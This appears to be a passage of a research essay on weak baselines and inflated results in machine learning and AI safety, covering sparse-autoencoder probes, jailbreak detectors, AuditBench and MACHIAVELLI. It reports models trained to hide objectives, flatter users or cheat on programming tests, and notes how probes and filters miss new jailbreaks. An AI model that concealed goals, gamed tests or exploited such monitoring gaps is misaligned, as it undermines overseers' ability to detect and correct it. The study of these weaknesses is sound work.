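| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, puzzles with newly defined operations | 27.2 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama, the same puzzles | 60.4 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen, synthetic logic puzzles | 1.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 42.6 |

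Correct rewards worked best in every row. Random rewards helped Llama on the operation puzzles, which it could already solve, and hurt it on mathematics, so Qwen is not the only model that can gain from random rewards. Neither model could complete the text of the operation puzzles when given part of it, which suggests that they had not memorised them. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards can help even without a leaked test. *Checking the Checkers* reports other work in which only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean test, and treats the question as open.

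The first row has the same weakness as the papers it was meant to clarify. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 64.6 on MATH-500, which is higher than the 57.5 that Wu and colleagues report after training with random rewards. The procedures differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but part of the gain from random rewards may again come from formatting. The Llama result on the operation puzzles is better evidence, because the model started from a high score.

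### A baseline weakened by bugs

A baseline can also be weak because of an error that its users have no reason to suspect. Reasoning models usually train first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they learn to imitate worked solutions, and then with reinforcement learning (RL). Starting in 2025, a series of papers proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results than the standard order. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that two software bugs had weakened the baselines in several of these papers.

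Most of the damage came from a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used program for training large networks. A batch of examples often doesn't fit into a graphics processor's memory, so DeepSpeed splits it into smaller pieces, computes an adjustment to the network from each piece, and applies the sum. To save more memory, users can have the computer's ordinary processor apply this sum. With this option on, DeepSpeed passed along only the adjustment from the first piece. When a batch was split into eight equal pieces, the network learned from only an eighth of the examples, and no error message appeared. The bug entered the code in September 2024.

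The other bug was in how some training programs averaged errors. Suppose one group of solutions contains 100 words and another contains 900. The correct average is the total error on all 1,000 words divided by 1,000. The programs instead averaged each group separately and then averaged the two results, so each word in the short group counted nine times as much as a word in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT with and without each bug, three times each, and averaged its scores on six tests:

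| Training code | Average score |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate program without either bug | 53.8 |

The last row is a good check, because a program with different code scored nearly the same as the repaired one. The mixed methods ran in software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline. Some later papers reused these lowered scores without knowing about the bug. The Prefix-RFT paper took its baseline from the paper on LUFFY, an earlier mixed method, much as metric learning researchers had copied the 2016 scores.

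One competitor, SRFT, had a tuning problem instead. The SRFT paper trained its SFT baseline with a tenth of the learning rate used in the other papers. With the more common settings, the baseline's score rose from 48.3 to 53.8, and SRFT's lead over it shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

With working code, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five mixed methods. A shortened version with a tenth of the RL steps and a higher learning rate still scored 55.6 with little more than half of LUFFY's computation, so extra computation can't explain the advantage over LUFFY. SRFT still led on three tests outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues point out that a mixed method might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, which none of these papers had tried.

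DeepSpeed's developers have accepted the fix. A reviewer could not have found the problem from the original papers, because the researchers could truthfully say they had trained the baseline with standard software and sensible settings.

### Optimisers and claimed speedups

Research on optimisers, the algorithms that determine how far and in which direction to change a network's parameters at each step, has long had the same problem. Most developers of language models have used an optimiser called AdamW for years, while many papers have claimed that a replacement trains models up to twice as fast.

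The AlgoPerf benchmark, run by the industry group MLCommons, fixes the tuning rules in advance. Each competing algorithm trains the same set of networks on the same hardware, and its score depends on how quickly it reaches a fixed level of performance. In one division, each team submits one range of hyperparameters for all the tasks, and the organisers draw five settings from it in each of five repetitions. In the other, the algorithm gets no outside tuning, so any adjustment it makes counts towards its time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo won the division with outside tuning, training about 28% faster than a well-tuned relative of AdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW won the other by about 8%.

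In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned ten optimisers for language models, separately for several model sizes and amounts of data. Papers had claimed that alternatives to AdamW were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best were about 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. For a small model, changing just the learning rate in a commonly copied AdamW recipe could double training speed, matching the largest claimed improvement.

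Some of the new optimisers are better even after equal tuning, which makes their advantage easier to believe. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimisers could change during training, so a comparison that stops early may pick the wrong winner. The advantage shrank as models grew, so even a fair test on a small model can overstate the gain on a large one.

### Who tunes the re-run

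Researchers who repeat other people's experiments also make choices, and they can have an incentive to find that a famous method fails, because that result will attract more attention than confirming that it works. Chandak and colleagues chose seven papers that had been popular on social media, the most viewed of which had 500,000 views or more. Surprising results spread most widely there and are more likely than others to be wrong, so the share of weak baselines among the seven is not a reliable estimate of the rate across the whole field.

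The new method can also be the one that gets too little effort. In the metric learning study, the FastAP loss function did poorly with the common batch size of 32. When Musgrave and colleagues repeated the bird test with batches of 256, it performed about as well as the others. Using the same batch size for every method had put FastAP at a disadvantage, even though it seemed fair. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once, because of the cost, and got an average of 46.3, while the original LUFFY paper reported 50.1. Their main conclusion holds with either number, since the repaired baseline scored 57.0, but its lead over LUFFY is 10.7 points using their result and 6.9 using the original one.

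Sometimes a paper describes its method too ambiguously for others to re-run it faithfully. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared eight methods for learning from few images with an ordinary classifier, tuning all of them on six datasets. The ordinary classifier beat seven of the methods and roughly matched the eighth. In one example, tuning had raised its accuracy from about 46% to 58%. But one of the seven beaten methods used three special loss functions that Brigato and colleagues could not reconstruct from the original paper. They tested its network design with a standard loss instead, so the ordinary classifier's win over it is weak evidence about the complete method.

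Giving every method the same number of tries doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Fifty tries search one important setting much more thoroughly than they search the combinations of five. Dodge and colleagues' results showed that the winner can also change with the number of tries. AlgoPerf deals with part of this by having inventors choose the range of settings for their own algorithm. The organisers then draw settings from that range and run the tests, so an inventor who loses can't easily blame someone else's tuning.

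## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues checked their own work, whereas the re-runs of metric learning losses, reasoning models and optimisers mostly came from researchers checking other people's. The team found an advantage for probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) three times, and each time much of it disappeared when they tried a stronger baseline or a fairer way of choosing the winner. The two lead authors described these results in a post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, where they admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

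### Why an SAE might improve a probe

An ordinary probe is trained on a model's activations, while an SAE probe is trained on the features an SAE computes from them. This step loses information, since no SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly. The ordinary probe should therefore do at least as well when there are plenty of well-labelled examples.

The loss could be worth accepting when examples are few or labels are unreliable. Most of these tests used Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model whose activations at each layer are lists of about 3,500 numbers. A probe with 3,500 weights can fit twenty examples in countless ways, most of which will fail on new text. If the SAE has a feature for basketball players, a probe for that property needs only one weight and is much less likely to fail in this way.

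In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published some early evidence for this idea in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. They had only one dataset and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

### Testing what SAE probes add

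To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the model on every text in a dataset and took the activations of the last token (a word or part of one) at layer 20. The SAE turned these into a list of features *z*. For each feature *i* they computed

*d*ᵢ = | average of *z*ᵢ over positive examples − average of *z*ᵢ over negative examples |

and kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences. They then trained logistic regression, a simple weighted sum converted into a probability, on those features alone. As baselines they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network. They scored every probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

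A method that does worse than the baselines on average can still be useful if it is the best choice for some datasets. The researchers therefore tested whether SAE probes help someone who can choose a different method for each dataset. For each of the 113 datasets, they chose the baseline with the best validation score and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. The change in test score measures how much adding SAE probes helps. It can be negative if an SAE probe looks best on the validation data but does worse than the chosen baseline on the test data. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

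The researchers had expected that, so they went on to four conditions in which they thought SAEs might help:

| Condition | What they changed | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
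| Covariate shift | Test texts unlike the training texts (8 datasets) | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

They also tested two explanations for the failure under covariate shift. The probes might have relied on irrelevant features that happened to fit the training texts, or the relevant features might not have worked on new kinds of text. To check the first explanation, they had a language model rank the features in three probes by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the datasets, much less than the shift had lowered it. The evidence for the second explanation was stronger. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room",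 and the SAE had a feature for it that scored 0.99 in English. When they translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

### Three advantages that disappeared

Kantamneni and Engels had called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit in a post published a few months before the paper, which concluded that they were not. Across the post's 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When about a third of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes won on about 40% of the datasets, and with more wrong labels, on over 60%.

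The researchers were initially excited that SAE probes won on some very noisy datasets, but they had identified those wins by taking the highest test score, which rewards luck. When they chose probes by validation score, they could not reliably tell in advance where the SAE probe would win, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance. In the paper's difficult conditions, choosing by validation score selected SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, with no average gain.

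This does not fully explain why the large advantage under label noise vanished. The post counted wins and used an SAE with a million features, while the paper compared average scores and used one with 16,000. Either change could have contributed.

The researchers had also thought that only an SAE could reveal certain flaws in a dataset. In one dataset, the task was to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. A single SAE feature did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style. Neel Nanda, a co-author, then suggested running the ordinary probe over a large collection of other text to see what activated it most. Punctuation did, so the same flaw could be found without an SAE.

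Another SAE feature pointed to wrongly labelled sentences in CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Logistic regression pointed to such sentences too, but here the SAE kept part of its advantage. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and a quarter of the labels differed from the result of the vote. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The researchers also found such problems much easier to spot with an SAE, because tools for browsing its features already existed. They suspect that their check on the logistic regression probe would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

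The last reversal concerned texts in which the evidence is spread over many tokens. Bricken and colleagues had taken each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same. Against ordinary probes that read only the last token, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But now only the SAE probe could see the whole text. The researchers therefore built a baseline that could do so too. It gives token *t*, with activations *x*ₜ, the weight

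*a*ₜ = exp(*x*ₜ·*q*) / Σₛ exp(*x*ₛ·*q*)

and scores the text as Σₜ *a*ₜ(*x*ₜ·*v*). During training, the probe learns *q*, which determines which tokens count, and *v*, which determines what to look for in them. With this baseline available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

These percentages probably represent only a few datasets each. The paper reports 60 datasets in this test, but none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 60. They would match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Still, the reversal helps explain Anthropic's earlier result. Bricken and colleagues had also given their baseline whole texts, but they took the highest value of each raw activation, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly.

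The baselines in the final comparison had one advantage, since they came in five types while every SAE probe used logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAE probes might win with more work. They tried one published modification, which reduces each feature to on or off, but it did not help significantly. They mainly recommend putting equal effort into SAE probes and baselines.

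### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result on a task closer to safety work. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. They added jailbreaks, wording designed to make a model comply with forbidden requests, to some of the harmful prompts. They also disguised some harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 more from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not seen.

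The team had not expected SAE probes to win on familiar data, but thought they would cope better with new jailbreaks, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns. Instead, the SAE probes coped worse than an ordinary linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data, and those using about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

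The team had trained its SAEs on general text rather than on the chatbot's own conversations, so the SAEs might have lacked features that matter in a chat. The team tested this plausible excuse by training new SAEs on conversations and by giving the old ones extra training on them. Each approach closed only about half the gap with the simple baseline.

The baseline scored 0.999, so SAEs could hardly have beaten it, and the test could only show whether they came close. Nanda, who also co-wrote this study, said in the comments on the post that he would have been happy with slightly worse performance, but that a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts. The comparison also understates the usefulness of SAEs. While preparing the data, the team noticed an SAE feature for question marks, which led them to find that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this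 and other accidental patterns, which probably made the ordinary probe more reliable on new data.

DeepMind's team then moved most of its effort away from basic research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues write that their own experiment would not have been enough to justify this, but other projects had found simpler methods better at removing dangerous knowledge from a model and at steering it, which means pushing its answers towards a chosen topic. In the steering study, *AxBench*, asking the model to mention the topic worked better than strengthening the matching SAE feature. The few clear successes for SAEs involved easy or artificial tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it would be easier to find tasks where they beat other methods. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling behaviour in models.

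Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both negative studies, so the studies are not fully independent. But they had also helped develop Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that the studies tested, so they had good reason to hope the SAEs would do well. The DeepMind team published its findings as a series of informal notes because it did not think they would make a good paper.

### SAEs with random parts

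Researchers had usually judged SAEs by other measures, such as how well they reconstruct activations and how easily a person or a language model can describe their features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a good score on these measures shows that an SAE has found anything real.

The researchers first made artificial activations with known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, formed by adding about 20 feature directions from a set of 3,200. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct number to use at once. In the more realistic version, where some features were far rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, although they explained 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, recovered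 43%.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs found almost none. The task was therefore solvable, at least in that version, even though the features were compressed into 100 numbers. The scores for rebuilding activations did not show that three designs had failed. If SAEs also miss rare features in real models, that is a serious weakness for using them to find rare misbehaviour.

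Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for the second part of the study Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with deliberately crippled ones. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the activations. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move a limited distance from their random starting points. These are the results for one design on the smaller model Gemma-2-2B:

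| SAE | Variation explained | Probing accuracy, one feature | Probing accuracy, five features | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The last column measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others, such as the language people speak there. Guessing would give a probing accuracy of 0.50.

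Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline matched it on all of them. Across 30 comparisons, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30, at single-feature probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The nearly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical). It can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with some other direction that the SAE has learned, whereas two random directions in this model usually have a similarity of about 0.02.

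Even so, random directions reach a probing accuracy of 0.69, close to the 0.72 of trained SAEs. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit a given concept by chance. An SAE's score on these benchmarks means little without this baseline. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the benchmarks rather than a verdict on SAEs.

Features that are easy to describe are not necessarily useful. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and ranked them by how well a language model could describe their features and by how well they steered a model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so if you pick two of these SAEs at random, the one whose features are easier to describe steers better about 65% of the time.

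### How defenders replied

The main defences of SAEs appeared after the negative results. By the earlier arithmetic, explanations offered after the results deserve some weight, but until somebody tests them, they should not cancel the evidence against SAEs.

One reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that using the same layer for every task was unfair. Kantamneni and colleagues had chosen layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average, but a model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers. An ordinary probe can still work at the wrong layer by combining many weak signals, but an SAE probe with 16 features cannot. If this is right, SAE probes should gain more than ordinary ones when researchers choose each method's layer by validation score. Someone replied that this was a fair point but that they expected little difference. Nobody seems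 to have published this test, although Gemma Scope includes SAEs for every layer.

Another defence is that even a perfect SAE might fail these tests. Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove a bias from a classifier, argued in reply to DeepMind that an SAE could find every concept in a model and still not produce probes that generalise better. "Harmful intent", for instance, may be a mixture of many concepts that no small set of features captures. Kantamneni and colleagues had conceded something similar. Smith and colleagues chose their task because they thought an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on it, but wrote afterwards that they were no longer sure of this.

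This defence predicts that probes would gain little even from a model's true features. Kantamneni and colleagues suggested testing this on models trained to play board games, whose features are known, but nobody seems to have done this yet. Results from Smith and colleagues at DeepMind suggest that the defence is at best part of the answer. When they trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, rather than on a few features, its AUC on new jailbreaks was still 0.048 lower than with the original activations. The SAE had lost relevant information that a perfect one would have kept.

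If the defence is right and probes would not benefit even from perfect features, then SAEs lose one of their most practical uses. Marks accepted a version of this conclusion, and thought that some of the results should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole, not just for SAEs. He thought a fairer test was to let people read the descriptions of features and switch off the unwanted ones. He had done this with a classifier that guessed professions from biographies and had learned to rely on gender, but he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too.

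The most developed defence of SAEs is that they are for discovery. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) sort the published results into two groups. SAEs had lost to simple baselines when researchers named a concept in advance and wanted to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. They had done well when researchers did not know what they were looking for, such as when trying to find out which themes make people click on a news headline. An ordinary probe can't produce a list of unknown concepts, because training one requires labelled examples of a concept.

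The hope that SAEs would reveal unknown concepts is older than the negative results. The newer claim is that their failures at detection are little evidence against their value for discovery. Peng and colleagues made this distinction after seeing which tasks SAEs did well and badly on, much as Reread might conclude after its results that rereading was meant for long requests. They did so openly, and the distinction clearly predicts that SAEs should beat other ways of searching on new tasks where nobody knows the answer beforehand. The ChatGPT dataset is a small counterexample, since a simple check on an ordinary probe found the same flaw, though only after the SAE had shown the researchers that there was something to find.

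### SAEs in model audits

Auditing an AI model for hidden problems is a good test of discovery, and it matters more for safety than headlines do. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The teams used SAEs among other techniques. But Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning, which requires no access to the model's activations, was a good baseline for the same task.

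*AuditBench* (2026) made this kind of test repeatable. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and not to disclose it. An AI agent investigates each model and tries to name the behaviour. The researchers gave the agent different tools and measured how often it succeeded with each. It succeeded most often with black-box tools, which use a second language model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation and don't examine that model's activations.

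Five white-box tools, which do use activations, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. These averages cover all five tools, so they don't show how much SAEs contributed. Anthropic's summary says that white-box tools helped mainly with the easier models.

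The summary also describes tools that produced accurate evidence which the agent failed to use. In one case, an SAE revealed a feature for the format of programming contests in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, but the agent never followed it up. A better investigator might have, so defenders of SAEs can still argue that the problem was the agent. Giving the same tools to skilled people or stronger agents would test this. Even so, *AuditBench* counts against the strong form of the discovery defence, since a simpler kind of tool was better at finding unknown behaviours.

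The best evidence in favour of SAEs is that Anthropic keeps using them. The system card, a report published with Claude Opus 4.6, lists SAE features among the practical tools in the model's alignment assessment. Anthropic also used SAEs in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) called the company's most capable model to date. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary, the researchers trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the network. The SAE had features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and the researchers calculated which features had influenced the model's behaviour.

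These audits had consequences for the company, so its researchers presumably found the SAEs worth the effort. But we can't tell from the audits whether a simpler method would have found the same problems. Anthropic could test this by asking two equally skilled teams to audit the same model with the same tools, except that only one team could use SAEs.

### The dispute in late 2026

There is now a strong case for trying an ordinary probe first when detecting a known concept with labelled examples. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that the choice of baseline is one reason their conclusions conflict. For example, one study found that SAE classifiers did better on safety-related data, but compared them only with probes that read the last token. The studies also used different models, data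 and ways of selecting features, so Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that baselines may not fully explain the conflict. A newer comparison of methods for controlling which language a model answers in agrees with the older steering results. A simple method scored 84.5 with raw activations and 42.3 with SAE features, although the two versions also used different layers.

It is less clear how much better SAEs can become. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released over about fourteen months and found no significant improvement in probing. But *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a new encoder that compares each feature with only the direction of an activation, ignoring its size. On eight probing datasets, the accuracy of the best single feature rose from 0.67 to 0.81, although the SAE rebuilt the activations no better than before. This supports DeepMind's view that some of the flaws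 may be fixable, and confirms that SAEs can improve at probing without improving at rebuilding activations.

However, the improvement is over an older SAE, not an ordinary probe, as in some other recent work. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets to compare SAEs with simpler methods. These datasets have become a standard benchmark, but *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses them to compare SAEs with one another, so a new design can rank first and still perform worse than logistic regression.

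## What unreported failures cost safety research

A team that chooses an SAE because it tops such a ranking could end up with a monitor that catches less than the ordinary probe it replaced. Nobody has calculated how much mistakes like this harm AI safety as a whole. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, such as how far a score falls once the comparison is fair, but they have mostly inferred the consequences, which include months of wasted work, safeguards that people trust too much, mistaken beliefs about how dangerous models are, and policies based on those beliefs.

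### Effort spent on ideas that had already failed

Kantamneni and Engels first described SAE probes as useful, then withdrew that judgment in their paper a few months later. In the meantime, anyone who started a project based on the first judgment was relying on an advantage that didn't exist. We don't know how many people did, because researchers who abandon a project seldom record why.

The evidence of duplicated effort in safety research consists of arguments and personal accounts. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees of AI companies, argues that when companies keep safety research to themselves, each needs its own team to study the same questions. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies have already tried. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the safety work there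 went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research on threats to human survival, but Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing such work on several projects.

The same essay acknowledges that researchers probably have harmless reasons for most of what they leave unpublished. Writing a paper takes time, many findings are minor, and some could help people misuse a model. The essay doesn't estimate how much work anyone repeated or how much of the unpublished research consists of failures.

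The waste could be large even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose it takes twelve weeks to try the idea behind Reread and three weeks to write up the failure. The report would save time overall if it had more than a one-in-four chance of stopping another group from repeating the attempt. But Reread's developers would be spending three weeks of their own time to save someone else twelve. A report can also do harm if the method failed only because of a bug and the report discourages a group that would have made it work.

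*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a public register that might stop researchers from "all trying the same bad idea first". Its author doubts it would be worthwhile, partly because negative results take effort to write up and researchers may not respect the venue where they appear. The register could even increase duplication if people copied projects they saw there.

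Much of the effort in a young field would be lost even with perfect reporting. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends interpretability but says it has not come close to its goal of making AI safer. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using tools that examine its internals. Potts doesn't blame inflated findings for the slow progress, and interpretability may just be hard. So we can't blame bad reporting for all the work that went into disappointing methods. But negative results can redirect effort, as they did when DeepMind's team got them and moved most of its work away from basic SAE research.

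### A filter that looks better than it is

Suppose a company builds ten variants of a filter that blocks harmful requests, and each variant truly catches 85% of them. The company tests every variant on its own set of 100 harmful requests and keeps the one with the highest score. A score from 100 requests has a standard deviation of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points. By the formula for the best of *k* runs, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The chosen filter will therefore appear to catch about 90.5% of harmful requests. The formula assumes a bell curve, and an exact calculation gives 90.3%.

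If people then send 10,000 harmful requests, the company will expect about 950 to get through. In fact about 1,500 will, or 58% more.

The search also weakens any rule that depends on the score. If the company releases a filter only when it catches at least 90 of the 100 test requests, each variant has about a 10% chance of passing, even though none of them is good enough. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 65%.

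Retesting the winner on new requests would remove the bias on average, though with only 100 requests the estimate would still typically be off by 3 or 4 points. A larger first round would also help. With 1,000 requests per variant, the best would appear to catch about 86.7%, and the company would expect 1,330 misses. Even a perfect estimate applies only to requests like those in the test, and people trying to get past a filter look for requests it misses.

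Independent tests have often found published defences weaker than their authors reported. But outside tests can mislead too, since a critic who uses a generous measure of attack success could make a sound defence look weak. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chouldechova and co-authors on attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. Differences in these rates between systems often have more to do with how researchers measured them than with the quality of the attacks.

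Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that safety claims tend to come with less evidence the more important they are, the reverse of the usual pattern. Anyone can rerun a standard image classification test, because the code, the trained model and the test images are public. But when a company concludes that a new model poses little risk, it usually withholds much of what others would need to check that conclusion. This is their judgment of typical practice, which they illustrate with examples. They did not count how many claims of each kind others could reproduce.

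The inflation is therefore easy to calculate for an invented filter and possible to measure for a real one, but the resulting harm is harder to establish. A request the filter misses hurts someone only if the model also complies, the answer is useful, and no other safeguard stops the user. No public investigation seems to have traced a real incident to a negative result missing from a safety paper.

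### Results that make models look too dangerous

Selective results can also exaggerate danger. In MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, AI agents play text adventure games in which they earn points for reaching goals. Researchers count how often the agents seek power, reduce other characters' wellbeing, or commit violations such as killing, stealing and spying. The benchmark's headline statistics come from only 30 of its 134 games.

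The developers chose these 30 because agents trained to maximise points behaved badly in them. They then reported that such an agent was less moral than one that acted at random. A critic who tried to reproduce the benchmark objected that this finding is largely a result of how the games were chosen. The finding doesn't show whether training agents to maximise points makes them less moral in the other 104 games, and the selection rule suggests that the effect is weaker there, or even reversed.

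The developers did disclose the rule in one sentence of their paper. They had a reasonable motive, since a benchmark about the conflict between success and ethics needs games where the two conflict. That justifies using the 30 games to study how agents handle the conflict, but not making a general statement about agents that chase points. The developers do not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism.

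The critic also found that the agents had very different amounts of practice. The point-maximising agent trained for 50,000 steps on each game. A game lasts about 100 steps, so the agent played each one about 500 times, or perhaps 8,000 if, as the critic suspects, the code ran sixteen copies at once. The language models had no practice and saw only the current scene. This tuning asymmetry makes the comparison between the two kinds of agent hard to interpret.

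People still use the benchmark. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* describes how a programmer recently added it to Inspect, a collection of more than 200 AI tests co-developed by the UK's AI Security Institute. The programmer then tested several Claude models on the same 30 games, and surprisingly often they behaved no better than an agent acting at random. Each model played each game once, except the most expensive one, which played only 24 games before the programmer's credits ran out. The programmer also found that the original code chooses at random when it can't read a model's answer. A model that ignores the answer format would therefore score much like the random agent, whatever its ethics. The Claude tests used a different system for reading answers, so this may not have affected them.

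### Failures that outlive the models

Reports of failure can also make AI look less capable than it is. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) described how researchers trying to resist hype had begun to exaggerate the limits of language models. His main example is a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to a reading test. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100, down from 81 on the ordinary test. By 2019, newer systems scored 69 with the same distractions, but later papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

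Bowman also took a random sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a newer model scored 96%. Most of the code used to analyse BERT could have handled the newer model too. Ten papers are too few to estimate how often academics tested outdated models, but the practice was still enough of a concern in 2026 for *Frontier Lag* to audit it.

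Another kind of exaggeration comes from tests that researchers build out of questions a particular model got wrong. That model will score zero on such a test however good it is. The test is useful for finding weaknesses, but not for measuring overall ability.

Bowman worried that a company that sees its system working well will stop listening to researchers who call it useless, even when they correctly warn that it is biased. He also worried that if experts underestimate current systems, society will be badly prepared for stronger ones. Language models have since become far more capable than the ones he discussed, so the second worry looks well founded.

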